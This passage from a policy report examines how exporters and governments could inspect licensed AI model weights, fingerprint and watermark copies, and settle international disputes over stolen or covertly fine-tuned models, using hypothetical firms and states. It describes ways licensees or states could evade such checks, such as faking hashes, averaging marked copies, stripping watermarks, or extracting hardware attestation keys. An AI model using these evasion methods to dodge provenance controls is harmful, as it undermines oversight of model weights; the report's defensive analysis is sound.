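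The Bureau rates a check favourable, unfavourable (the buyer misused or moved the goods) or unverified (the officer couldn't finish the check). After an unfavourable or unverified rating, it should put the buyer on a watch list so that officials look harder at future licences. An unfavourable rating should also start an investigation. In 13 of the neglected cases, the Bureau had not added the buyer to the list.

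In China, the Ministry of Commerce must approve each visit. For some licences, the buyer must also get an End-User Statement from the ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) quotes an American official as saying that China allowed no checks for over two years before October 2022.

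That month the Bureau set deadlines for these checks. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that a company goes on the Unverified List if officials can't complete a check within 60 days of requesting it. After another 60 days without a completed check, the Bureau starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, even if the company's government caused the delay. Over the following year the Bureau completed more than 130 checks in China.

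A company on the Unverified List can still buy goods that need no licence, but it must first sign a statement. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, it must agree to checks on any controlled item from its transactions of the past five years. It normally gets off the list by passing a check.

### Why weights are harder to inspect than chips

A chip can be in only one place, so if a licence covers 1,000 chips and an inspector finds all 1,000 with the right serial numbers, the buyer hasn't passed any of them on. In March 2026 American prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. An inspector who visited the supposed buyers could have noticed that servers were missing.

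With weights, by contrast, a licensee could send a copy of Calder-1 to a partner on Monday and show the inspector a complete, unaltered Calder-1 on Tuesday. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, a 10-gigabit connection can transmit it in about 13 minutes:

8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

Licence terms are hard to enforce even for chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that officials will struggle to audit the conditions on Nvidia's H200 chips once the chips are in China.

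### Inspecting a licensed model

Suppose Calder gets a licence to send Calder-1 to Tarn, a foreign telephone company that will run it as a customer-service chatbot in its own data centre.

At delivery, Calder and an official record the hash of the files and a compressed fingerprint of the weights, and Tarn signs for both. Calder also runs a set of prompts and saves the answers and word probabilities. It does this on Tarn's machines because the same model can give slightly different probabilities on different chips.

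Under the licence, Tarn may quantize the model and fine-tune it on customer records, but may not merge it with other models or pass it on. Before putting a new version into service, Tarn must register the version's hash and keep the training logs. Some chip licences already impose duties that continue after delivery, such as the customer checks required of Chinese recipients.

Inspectors need to test the model that is answering customers, because Tarn could prepare a clean copy for them on another machine. They pick a server in use, read the weights from it and compute the hash. If Tarn has quantized a registered version, the inspectors can repeat the quantization with the same settings and see whether they get the same file. If no hash matches, they compare the weights themselves with the registered versions. A strong similarity reveals an undeclared change, most likely fine-tuning. The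 inspectors would then ask for the logs to find out how much training Tarn did.

Tarn controls the server's software, which might report a false hash. The inspectors should therefore also take a sample of recent customer conversations and check how probable the registered version finds the replies. If Tarn sends a share f of conversations to another model, the chance that a random sample of n conversations misses them all is

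(1 − f)ⁿ

A random sample of 300 conversations has about a 5% chance of missing a model that wrote 1% of them, assuming that each conversation is long enough to reveal which model wrote it. Tarn could also edit its records, so officials should chat with the service as ordinary customers in the weeks before the visit and save the replies.

The inspectors then compare Calder-1's fingerprint with that of every other model on Tarn's servers. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes two minutes per model, and at that speed 40 models would take 80 minutes. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the inspectors could expect 0.04 false alarms, so they would avoid the many false alarms that are the main problem with scanning a hub. If Tarn had secretly built a sales assistant from Calder-1, this comparison would probably find it, as long as the score does not depend on the order of the hidden units.

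Finally, both sides sign a log of the hashes, the times, the tests and any servers that Tarn kept closed. The Bureau could then use its existing ratings. An undeclared derivative would make the check unfavourable, and a closed server would make it unverified.

None of this would find a copy that Tarn keeps somewhere else. The licence could make it harder to send the weights out by limiting the speed of the data centre's outgoing connection. A limit of 1 megabit per second would leave room for ten thousand tokens of chatbot replies per second, which need 0.32 megabits per second at about four bytes per token, but sending Calder-1's terabyte would take 93 days. Inspectors could check that the limit was in place, but it wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

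The Bureau would also need staff who can run lineage tests. Its officers are law-enforcement agents, and testing a model would take longer than counting boxes. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Bureau had 585 funded positions in 2024 and no long-term workforce plan. The Commerce Department's auditors also reported in May 2026 that the Bureau had no detailed procedures for end-use checks, and lineage tests must follow an exact procedure. But few companies would hold licences for frontier weights, so the Bureau could visit all of them.

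### Marked copies

If a hidden copy surfaces, a mark in the weights can show which licensee it came from. Meta shared its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*). A different mark in each researcher's copy could have shown whose copy leaked.

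The simplest scheme plants different secret triggers in each licensed copy, but it fails if two licensees cooperate. They can run both copies on every question and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. Each trigger is in only one copy, so the copies disagree on all of them, and the licensees' shared service never gives an answer that would identify either copy.

Nasery and colleagues solve this by planting each trigger in a random subset of the copies. With four licensees, A to D, a small version could use six triggers, one for each pair:

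| Trigger | Copies that have it | Marked answer if A leaks alone? | Marked answer if A and B cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A, C | Yes | No |
| 3 | A, D | Yes | No |
| 4 | B, C | No | No |
| 5 | B, D | No | No |
| 6 | C, D | No | No |

Each marked answer adds a point to every licensee whose copy has that trigger. If A leaks alone, A scores 3 and the others score 1 each. If A and B cooperate, they score 1 each and C and D score 0. A and B can't hide trigger 1 because both copies give the same answer, so they see nothing wrong.

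Six triggers are too few to justify an accusation, though. If A leaked alone and fine-tuning erased triggers 2 and 3, the scores would again be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and Calder would wrongly accuse B. With 100 triggers per pair, Calder could distinguish a leak by A alone from cooperation between A and B, even if fine-tuning erased 40% of the triggers at random. If A leaked alone, it would score about 180 and the others about 60 each. If A and B cooperated, both would score about 60 and the others 0.

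Larger groups need far more triggers. In simulations with 2,048 copies, Nasery and colleagues identified a member of a group of three almost every time once there were more than 2,048 triggers in total, or about 500 per copy. Their formula for a number of triggers that is always enough grows with the size K of the group as

2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹

so going from two cooperating licensees to three multiplies it by about 20, and going to four multiplies it by another 25. But a group of K also has to run K models for every question, which makes large groups expensive. The method guarantees finding only one member, who may or may not name the others.

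Licensees can avoid that expense by averaging their weights into a single model. *DNF* (2026) reports that one type of planted trigger largely vanished when the marked model was averaged in equal parts with an unmarked one. Triggers built from rare tokens survived better, but Nasery and colleagues point out that a company running the model can easily filter out these unusual prompts.

Liu, Shin and Wang instead give each licensee a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values. They train one small weight change for each of the 64 combinations of position and value, then add the 16 that match a licensee's code to that licensee's copy. Adding them takes a few seconds per copy. Calder could read the code from the weights, which suits an inspection because it uses up no triggers.

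Tests on five open models of up to about 30 billion weights identified the right licensee from the weights every time, even among 10,000 licensees. Tests using only the model's text recovered the full code in 234 of 240 trials. Light fine-tuning did little damage, but it lasted only 300 steps with two examples each, much less than the few weeks of training in Harbour's case.

Averaging two copies blends their codes. Suppose the codes have four symbols, and A has 3102, B has 3201, C has 3101 and D has 3202. The average of A and B shows a 3 in the first position, a 0 in the third, and a mixture of 1 and 2 in the second and fourth. The average of C and D shows the same, so Calder can't tell which pair cooperated. Longer codes make such coincidences rare. With 16 symbols and 10,000 licensees, Liu, Shin and Wang identified every member of groups of up to five. They also report finding at least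 one member of a group of 100, but that experiment had only 100 licensees, so any name would have been correct.

These tests covered only averaging, and licensees could combine their copies in other ways. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes marks that disable any model made by combining copies of an image generator, so nobody has to trace it. A comparable defence for language models would be valuable because it would take effect before the combined model spread.

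Marks also create a risk for the licensees. Calder can make another copy with A's mark, so a leak from Calder's own offices could look like A's fault. An official could reduce this risk by choosing the codes and adding the marks on a machine at Calder's site, without giving Calder the list or the marked files.

### Keeping the weights out of the licensee's hands

Instead of delivering weights, Calder could run Calder-1 in its own data centre and let Tarn send it questions. Tarn would then have no copy to hide, and Calder could cut off access at any time. But Tarn would have to trust Calder with its customers' conversations, and could lose the service overnight if the American government intervened, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Tarn could still distill the model from its answers.

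Calder could build the data centre closer to Tarn. The November 2026 chip rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster notes that qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American exporter might therefore find it easier than a local company to host a model in one of these countries.

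Tarn could instead keep the server while the weights stay encrypted, except inside the chips that run the model. Before Calder sends the decryption key, the hardware would sign a report of the software it has loaded, and Calder would check the report to confirm remotely which version was running. This protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 read data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the secret keys that sign such reports.

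Encrypted hardware still seems the best choice for a licensee that can't send its data abroad, as long as Calder also marks the copy and inspectors look for signs that somebody has opened the server. With this hardware, refusing an inspection would also have an immediate consequence. If the hardware needed a new key every month, Calder could withhold the next one, and Calder-1 would stop running on Tarn's servers. If Tarn had the unencrypted weights instead, the Bureau could threaten only its future purchases.

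## How could states settle a dispute over a suspected derivative?

A licensee that refuses an inspection can lose its next shipment of chips, but a foreign government that holds a suspected derivative may not need anything from the state accusing it. As of December 2026, no international tribunal hears disputes about where a model came from, and no treaty prohibits states from making derivatives of one another's models. The regimes for chemical weapons, nuclear material and trade have dealt with similar disputes. In most cases, a neutral body could establish the technical facts but often could not make a government act on them.

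### The US–China channel

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". This wording comes from the one item on AI in the Chinese list of results, reproduced in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American text beside the Chinese. The American text differs mainly in using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither text mentions model weights, copying or inspections.

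When the White House announced the channel, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. As of 17 November, the U.S. and Chinese governments still had not said who would staff it or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

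Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. An accusation of copying instead concerns a model that the other side holds. The channel could still carry a warning that a dangerous model had been stolen, but nothing published obliges the other government to answer. In the July exchange over Kimi K3, both sides made their case in public.

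The leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen added little that anyone could enforce. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi called for coordination on its risks, but that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which he called one of the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it will work. Inspectors can't check compliance with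 a promise that has no agreed wording, and a promise about derivatives would need more precise wording than most.

### What the proposals would cover

Researchers have drafted more detailed agreements, but most would regulate computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a cap of 10²⁴ operations on training a model and a lower cap of 10²³ on further training of an existing one. The lower cap would restrict some derivatives, but it would miss a lightly modified copy. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so in three weeks they could perform at most

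16 × 10¹⁵ × 1.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²² operations

Harbour's makers could therefore fine-tune a stolen Calder-1 for three weeks and stay under the cap. The draft does allow challenge inspections, in which one member asks inspectors to visit a site where it suspects another of cheating.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap. It describes six ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, but it concentrates on projects that use thousands of chips. Whistleblower protection would carry over best to smaller projects, because a whistleblower could report a stolen model of any size.

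*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposes an international AI tribunal alongside a new regulator. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes that an international organisation certify whole countries, and that members refuse imports made with AI from a country that fails certification. A finding would then have commercial consequences without a world court, but the organisation would still need a way to decide whether a particular model broke the rules.

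The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. It does not cover national defence, where a stolen frontier model would be most likely to end up.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig said the United States had physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies had used fungal poisons (trichothecenes) in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had described a yellow rain that made people ill. The physical evidence at that point was a sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia, which a university laboratory in Minnesota had tested.

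The US Army's own laboratory and Britain's Porton Down then tested many more samples and could not confirm the result. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen in the droppings of wild bees. Canadian researchers also found traces of the poisons in the blood of a few people in Thailand who had not been near any reported attack. A United Nations team could not get into Laos or Cambodia, and in 1982 it reported that it could neither prove nor dismiss the allegations. The United States never withdrew the accusation.

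The American officials made two mistakes that states could easily repeat in a lineage dispute. They announced a result before a second laboratory had confirmed it, and they did not know how often innocent samples would test positive. The first mistake was then hard to correct, because retracting the announcement would have embarrassed the government. A complaint about a model should therefore stay confidential until the laboratories have reported.

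### Naming the substance and naming the culprit

In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The British laboratory at Porton Down identified the agent, and Britain asked the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, to check. OPCW inspectors collected their own samples and sent them to independent laboratories. In April the organisation confirmed the British identification and noted the chemical's high purity, but did not name the country responsible. Britain blamed Russia based on other evidence, including intelligence.

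Because the work was divided, a government could accept the chemical findings without trusting British intelligence. A laboratory that finds Harbour to be a derivative of Calder-1 should likewise report only that technical finding.

Somebody still has to decide who was responsible. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations did this for chemical attacks in Syria until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators. A new OPCW team reported in April 2020 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in 2017. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

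Russia could not veto the OPCW votes because no member has a veto there. But by 2018 the organisation had two decades of practice in chemistry, and nearly every state had joined its treaty. A new body for AI models would have neither advantage, and governments would be more likely to accept it if it began with only the technical question.

### When a government refuses access

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. They asked to see two sites that seemed to store waste from the separation, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which lets it go beyond the places a country has declared. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the agency's board reported it to the Security Council.

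The International Atomic Energy Agency's board could find North Korea in breach without settling how much plutonium the country had made, because refusing a special inspection itself violated its obligations and was easy to prove. The consequences were weaker than the finding. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, a 1994 deal with the United States froze part of its nuclear programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

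The IAEA went further in drawing a conclusion from incomplete access in Syria. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and Syria let the IAEA visit the site once, in June 2008. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium, and Syria refused further visits. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, and its board voted 17 to 6 to find Syria in breach. The agency relied on the particles, satellite pictures and the building's layout as well as the refusal.

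On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the strongest right of access. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. The inspected state can protect its secrets by covering equipment and switching off computers, but must then make every reasonable effort to answer the concern another way. No member is publicly known to have requested such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments may fear that the target would retaliate with its own request, or that inspectors would find nothing.

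### Courts, experts and secrets

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears disputes only between states that have accepted its authority, but its first case closely resembles a dispute over a hidden model. In 1946 mines off the coast of Albania damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid them. In its 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case, the court held that when a state's exclusive control of its territory keeps a victim from getting direct proof, the victim should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Naval experts sent by the court found that Albanian lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

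An agreement on derivatives could use the same idea by making a state responsible for knowingly allowing a stolen model to be used on its territory. The accuser would then not have to identify the thief.

In the same case Britain refused, on grounds of secrecy, to give the court some naval orders, and the judges did not hold this against it. In 2007, when Bosnia asked to see the blacked-out parts of Serbian defence minutes in its genocide case, the court did not order Serbia to produce them, and it required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was so grave. A state accused of holding a derivative could cite both decisions.

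The court has also come to insist that experts be open to questioning. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, Argentina and Uruguay presented their scientists as members of their legal teams, so nobody could cross-examine them. The court complained, and in a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the parties' scientists testified as witnesses and were cross-examined.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) handles more of these problems in its ordinary work. A complaining country must first present enough evidence to support its claim, and the accused must then answer it. WTO panels can ask anyone for information and draw an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion against a party that withholds what it was asked for. In a 1999 dispute with Brazil, Canada refused to hand over details of aircraft financing, but the panel drew no adverse inference. The WTO's Appellate Body let that stand, though it said it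 might well have decided differently, and confirmed that members have a duty to provide what a panel requests.

The choice of experts also caused trouble in a long dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle. A panel consulted two scientists who had taken part in the safety assessments that the European Union was disputing, and in 2008 the Appellate Body held that this had denied the EU a fair hearing. A laboratory that had helped Calder design its fingerprint should be disqualified from testing Harbour for the same reason.

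In the disputes over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus, the parties protected their most sensitive business data by letting approved people read it only in designated rooms, on computers with no network connection. This kept the data from leaking while still letting the other side's lawyers challenge it.

### A procedure for model disputes

Suppose two countries, Arden and Velm, have agreed not to make or host derivatives of each other's registered models. Calder is in Arden and Harbour's makers are in Velm. The precedents suggest the following steps.

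1. **Complaint.** Arden files a confidential complaint with a small secretariat. It must show that it registered Calder-1 before Harbour appeared and explain why it suspects copying, for example with an output test that used suitable control models. It also has to say which innocent explanations it considered. Before filing, it saves several hundred of Harbour's replies, so that Velm can't quietly replace the model. Three experts can dismiss the complaint if the evidence is too thin.
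2. **Consultation.** Velm has two days to register hashes of Harbour's weights and saved checkpoints, and the governments then have 30 days to talk in private. Velm may be able to end the matter by naming a public ancestor or a licence.
3. **Laboratories and controls.** Each side strikes names from a list of approved laboratories, and the secretariat draws two of the rest by lot. Both sides propose control models, and the laboratories fix the method and threshold before seeing any result.
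4. **Test.** The two laboratories compare the models separately, as the OPCW's laboratories do with split samples.
5. **Reply.** Velm has 30 days to answer a positive result with training logs, checkpoints and computing records, and may question the examiners.
6. **Technical report.** The laboratories state how strongly the evidence supports descent compared with each innocent explanation. They do not say who copied the weights, or whether Velm's government knew.
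7. **Decision.** A separate body decides whether Velm broke the agreement and what should follow.
8. **Review.** Either side can ask for a new examination if somebody finds an error, a missing ancestor or a better test.

The second step has a deadline because private talks can drag on. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission to discuss doubts about compliance with their missile treaties. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that one of the treaties appeared to forbid. Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking spacecraft, and admitted the violation only in 1989. Still, the commission gave both sides a place to raise complaints without breaking off the treaty. The US–China dialogue could do the same if it acquired staff and an agenda.

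The test is harder because both models may be secret. Arden won't show Calder-1 to Velm's experts, and Velm won't send Harbour abroad. The laboratories could instead compare compressed fingerprints of the models. Each government would compute its fingerprint in its own vault while examiners watch, and only the fingerprints would leave the vaults. Both governments would use the same table of random numbers.

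To keep Velm from disguising Harbour against a table it already knows, the two governments should produce the table together, after both have registered the hashes of their weights. Arden picks a random number a and Velm picks b. Each publishes a commitment to its number, and then both reveal the numbers. The table comes from their joint hash:

seed = H(a ‖ b)

Since each side commits to its number before seeing the other's, neither can steer the result. Examiners would also have to check that the weights in Velm's vault produce the replies that Arden saved, or Velm could submit an unrelated model for testing.

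The laboratories should publish their technical report even if either government objects, and only penalties should require a vote. The WTO has had a good rule for this since 1995, under which it adopts panel reports unless every member, including the winner, objects. A body in which Velm or an ally had a veto would often end up like the UN-backed investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, which closed in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal.

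A state can also use review to block a finding. Since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals, because the United States blocked new appointments. A country that loses a case can therefore stop it by appealing. Under the model procedure, a request for review should leave the report in force until the reviewers change it, and both states should name the reviewers when they sign the agreement.

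### If Velm refuses the test

Suppose the output test indicates a 30% chance that Harbour derives from Calder-1, and Velm won't let examiners inspect the weights. Arden asks the body to treat the refusal as evidence of guilt.

How much the refusal proves depends on how often an innocent government would refuse. Harbour might be in use by Velm's army, and Velm might reasonably fear that examiners from other countries would steal it. If 95% of guilty governments would refuse and 60% of innocent ones would too, the likelihood ratio is

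0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6

which raises the probability of descent only from 30% to about 40%. Now suppose the procedure uses the compressed fingerprints, so that an innocent government has much less to lose, and only 10% of innocent governments would refuse. The ratio becomes 9.5 and the probability rises to about 80%.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has data on how governments would behave. But the calculation shows why an adverse inference is fair only if the body has offered a test that an innocent state could accept. It also explains why North Korea's refusal looked so suspicious, since the inspectors had asked for access to two waste sites, not to the country's military secrets.

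A rule on refusals could also harm an innocent state by exposing its work. If a weak complaint were enough to force a state to open its vault or lose the case, Arden and Velm could each file complaints to find out what the other was building. The screening in the first step reduces this risk, and so would a limit on how many complaints a state can bring each year. Arden should also have to submit Calder-1 to the same procedure on the same terms.

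Velm should be able to offer something in place of access, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of a state that restricts inspectors. It might show the training logs and checkpoints to a laboratory in a country that both sides trust. If it offers nothing, the body could state as proved that Velm had broken its duty to cooperate, and separately report how likely it is that the model is a derivative, giving its reasoning and marking the conclusion as unconfirmed. The first finding could justify a modest penalty, such as suspending Velm's vote. A heavier penalty should require independent evidence of copying, just as the IAEA relied on independent evidence for its finding on Syria. Scher and colleagues would let members respond to some violations with sabotage or force, and inferring copying from Velm's silence is far too weak a basis for either.

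### A great power can ignore the finding

The most serious objection to settling these disputes through a legal ruling is that the states most likely to steal a frontier model are also the ones best able to ignore the ruling. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal rejected China's broad claims in the South China Sea, and China, which had refused to take part, called the award null and void. Neither country changed its policy because of the ruling.

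Defenders of such bodies reply that other governments take their findings seriously. Britain, France, Germany and Australia have all relied on the South China Sea award in notes to the United Nations. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme, and that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded anyway, but without the new Security Council resolution it had sought, and France and Germany stayed out. A neutral laboratory could likewise help an innocent state by showing that a great power's accusation of copying was wrong.

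The record is mixed, though. After the Salisbury poisoning, more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats, most of them over two weeks before the OPCW published its results, so they relied on shared intelligence and their trust in Britain. Many governments also avoid taking sides. When OPCW members voted on Russia's proposal for a joint investigation, 17 abstained, more than voted on either side. Even Albania, a small state with little power to resist, took until the 1990s to pay the compensation the ICJ had ordered in 1949.

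Foreign buyers and hosting companies might act faster than diplomats. If Harbour is on sale abroad, a hospital choosing a chatbot or a data centre deciding whether to host one can act on a published finding without waiting for a vote. Governments could help by refusing to buy models that a neutral laboratory has linked to stolen weights, a smaller version of the import rule that Trager and colleagues propose. Lost sales would hurt Velm if it wanted to export Harbour. If it kept the model inside a defence ministry, it would have no foreign customers to lose, and Arden would probably have had no public replies on which to base a complaint.

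## Would detection deter states from theft or covert fine-tuning?

The risk of detection is likely to worry a company that sells abroad more than an intelligence service that keeps a stolen model to itself. Other governments can reach the company's customers, suppliers and bank accounts. An intelligence service has few of these, and its government probably assumes that other states spy on it too.

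Governments can discourage theft in two ways, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished around 1960. Deterrence by punishment threatens the thief with harm afterwards. Deterrence by denial makes theft harder, or the stolen goods less useful, so that it isn't worth attempting. Lineage tests mostly support punishment, because they work only after somebody has copied the weights. They can also support denial if model hubs and hosting companies use them to reject stolen models.

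### The expected penalty

Suppose Harbour's makers are deciding whether to build on stolen weights. They will pay a penalty P only if Harbour surfaces where testers can reach it, somebody tests it, the test detects the descent, and a government acts on the result. If s, t, d and a are the chances of these four steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened, then

expected penalty = s × t × d × a × P

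With invented chances of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, this gives

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × P ≈ 0.07 P

so only about 7% of the penalty remains. To outweigh the gain, P would have to be about 15 times as large as the gain. If the theft saved the nearly $200 million that Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra, P would have to be about $3 billion. Many firms couldn't pay that. Criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have also found that the likelihood of arrest deters people more than the severity of the sentence, so a huge but improbable penalty may work less well than the formula implies.

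| Change to the invented example | Share of the penalty that remains | Who could bring the change about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | |
| Tests detect every derivative (d = 1) | 7.5% | Researchers |
| Somebody tests every model that surfaces (t = 1) | 13.5% | Hubs, hosting companies, inspectors |
| Governments act on every finding (a = 1) | 13.5% | Governments |
| Every derivative surfaces (s = 1) | 22.5% | Whistleblowers, spies, or thieves who want to sell |

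Better tests directly improve only d, which is already high in this example. If Harbour's makers could disguise their model and cut d to 0.2, only 1.5% of the penalty would remain, and a test that could still identify the model would be worth much more. Better tests can also help indirectly. A cheap test lets hubs check more models, a reliable test of chatbot replies lets testers check models whose weights they can't get, and a known error rate gives officials one less reason to hesitate. But outsiders can't test a model that only a ministry has access to.

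The threat of punishment also deters theft only if innocent firms can expect to avoid it. If officials would punish Harbour's makers whether or not they had stolen anything, the threat would give the firm no reason not to steal. A government also can't deter anyone with a test it keeps entirely secret, but it can announce that it has one without revealing how it works.

### Models that never surface

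If an intelligence service uses a stolen model only on its own network, the chance that outsiders ever get to test it might be 2%. With the other three chances unchanged, the expected penalty would be less than 0.5% of the full penalty. For a firm that sells a chatbot abroad, the chance of outside testing might be 90%, which would make the expected penalty about 20% of the full one.

Some military uses of AI do become public. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. In one, members of an army unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise code. Others describe distilled models that help street cameras pick faces out of a crowd or help trace cyberattacks. Researchers have also found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But DeepSeek publishes its weights,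 so an army has no reason to hide that it uses them, while an army that had stolen Calder-1 would be unlikely to name it in a tender.

Cheung also reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military have worked on removing watermarks from a student model while keeping what it learned from its teacher. This is fair evidence that some of them want to hide a model's origins. Another paper he cites for this is weaker evidence, because its title concerns backdoor attacks in federated learning, in which several parties train a model together.

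Covert fine-tuning is harder to notice than theft. A government that holds Calder-1 lawfully doesn't have to break into anything, so Calder has no intrusion to detect, and a few weeks of training on a few machines uses too little computing to stand out. Outsiders would probably learn of it only from an insider or from an inspection that happened to find the modified copy. But a licensee usually has more to lose than a thief, because the exporting government can refuse the next version of the model or withhold the keys that its hardware needs. Punishment may therefore deter a licensee even when it wouldn't deter a rival's intelligence service.

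### After the 2014 indictments

The best evidence on whether detection deters states comes from hacking cases. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from companies including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, call these the first public American charges to allege explicitly that a foreign state took part in hacking. The next month Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese aerospace businessman who had helped military hackers find files on American aircraft. Chinese officials reportedly took his arrest more seriously than the indictment.

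In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking, and by September newspapers were reporting that he might use them against China. On 25 September he and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to give their own firms an advantage, or knowingly help others to do so.

Intrusions by suspected Chinese groups fell. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 for April 2014 alone, and Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports a 90% fall over two years.

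The pledge can't have started the fall, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. The indictment and Su Bin's arrest fit the timing better, but so do other causes. FireEye also credits Xi's reorganisation of the army, his campaign against officials who used state resources for their own purposes, and the publicity that followed its 2013 report on a Chinese army hacking unit. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, adds that the hackers may have learned to avoid FireEye's detection, chosen fewer targets or run into better defences. FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, so its count would fall whether hackers stopped or became better at hiding. A regulator counting stolen models would have the same problem.

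Hacking groups tracked by FireEye reacted in all three ways that a government might expect from thieves it had exposed. One changed nothing. Another replaced its tools after a report exposed one of them, and added features to avoid detection. A third apparently stopped attacking American organisations and broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan, but still used American computers as staging posts.

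By late 2017 American researchers reported that Chinese hacking for trade secrets had increased again. Some thought the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two people linked to the ministry over a 12-year hacking campaign against companies that run other companies' computer systems. Twelve American allies joined the United States in condemning China.

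China and the United States may never have agreed on what the pledge prohibited. Goldsmith and Williams point out that the prohibition depended on whether a hacker intended to give companies a commercial advantage, and that the two governments draw the line between business and national security differently. A ban on derivatives would be clearer in this respect, because whether one model derives from another doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

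American pressure probably contributed to the fall, since the indictment, the arrest and the threat of sanctions came close together and China then made a promise it had not made before. But the improvement lasted only two or three years, and much of the later work may have gone to a more discreet agency.

### Does naming the culprit deter?

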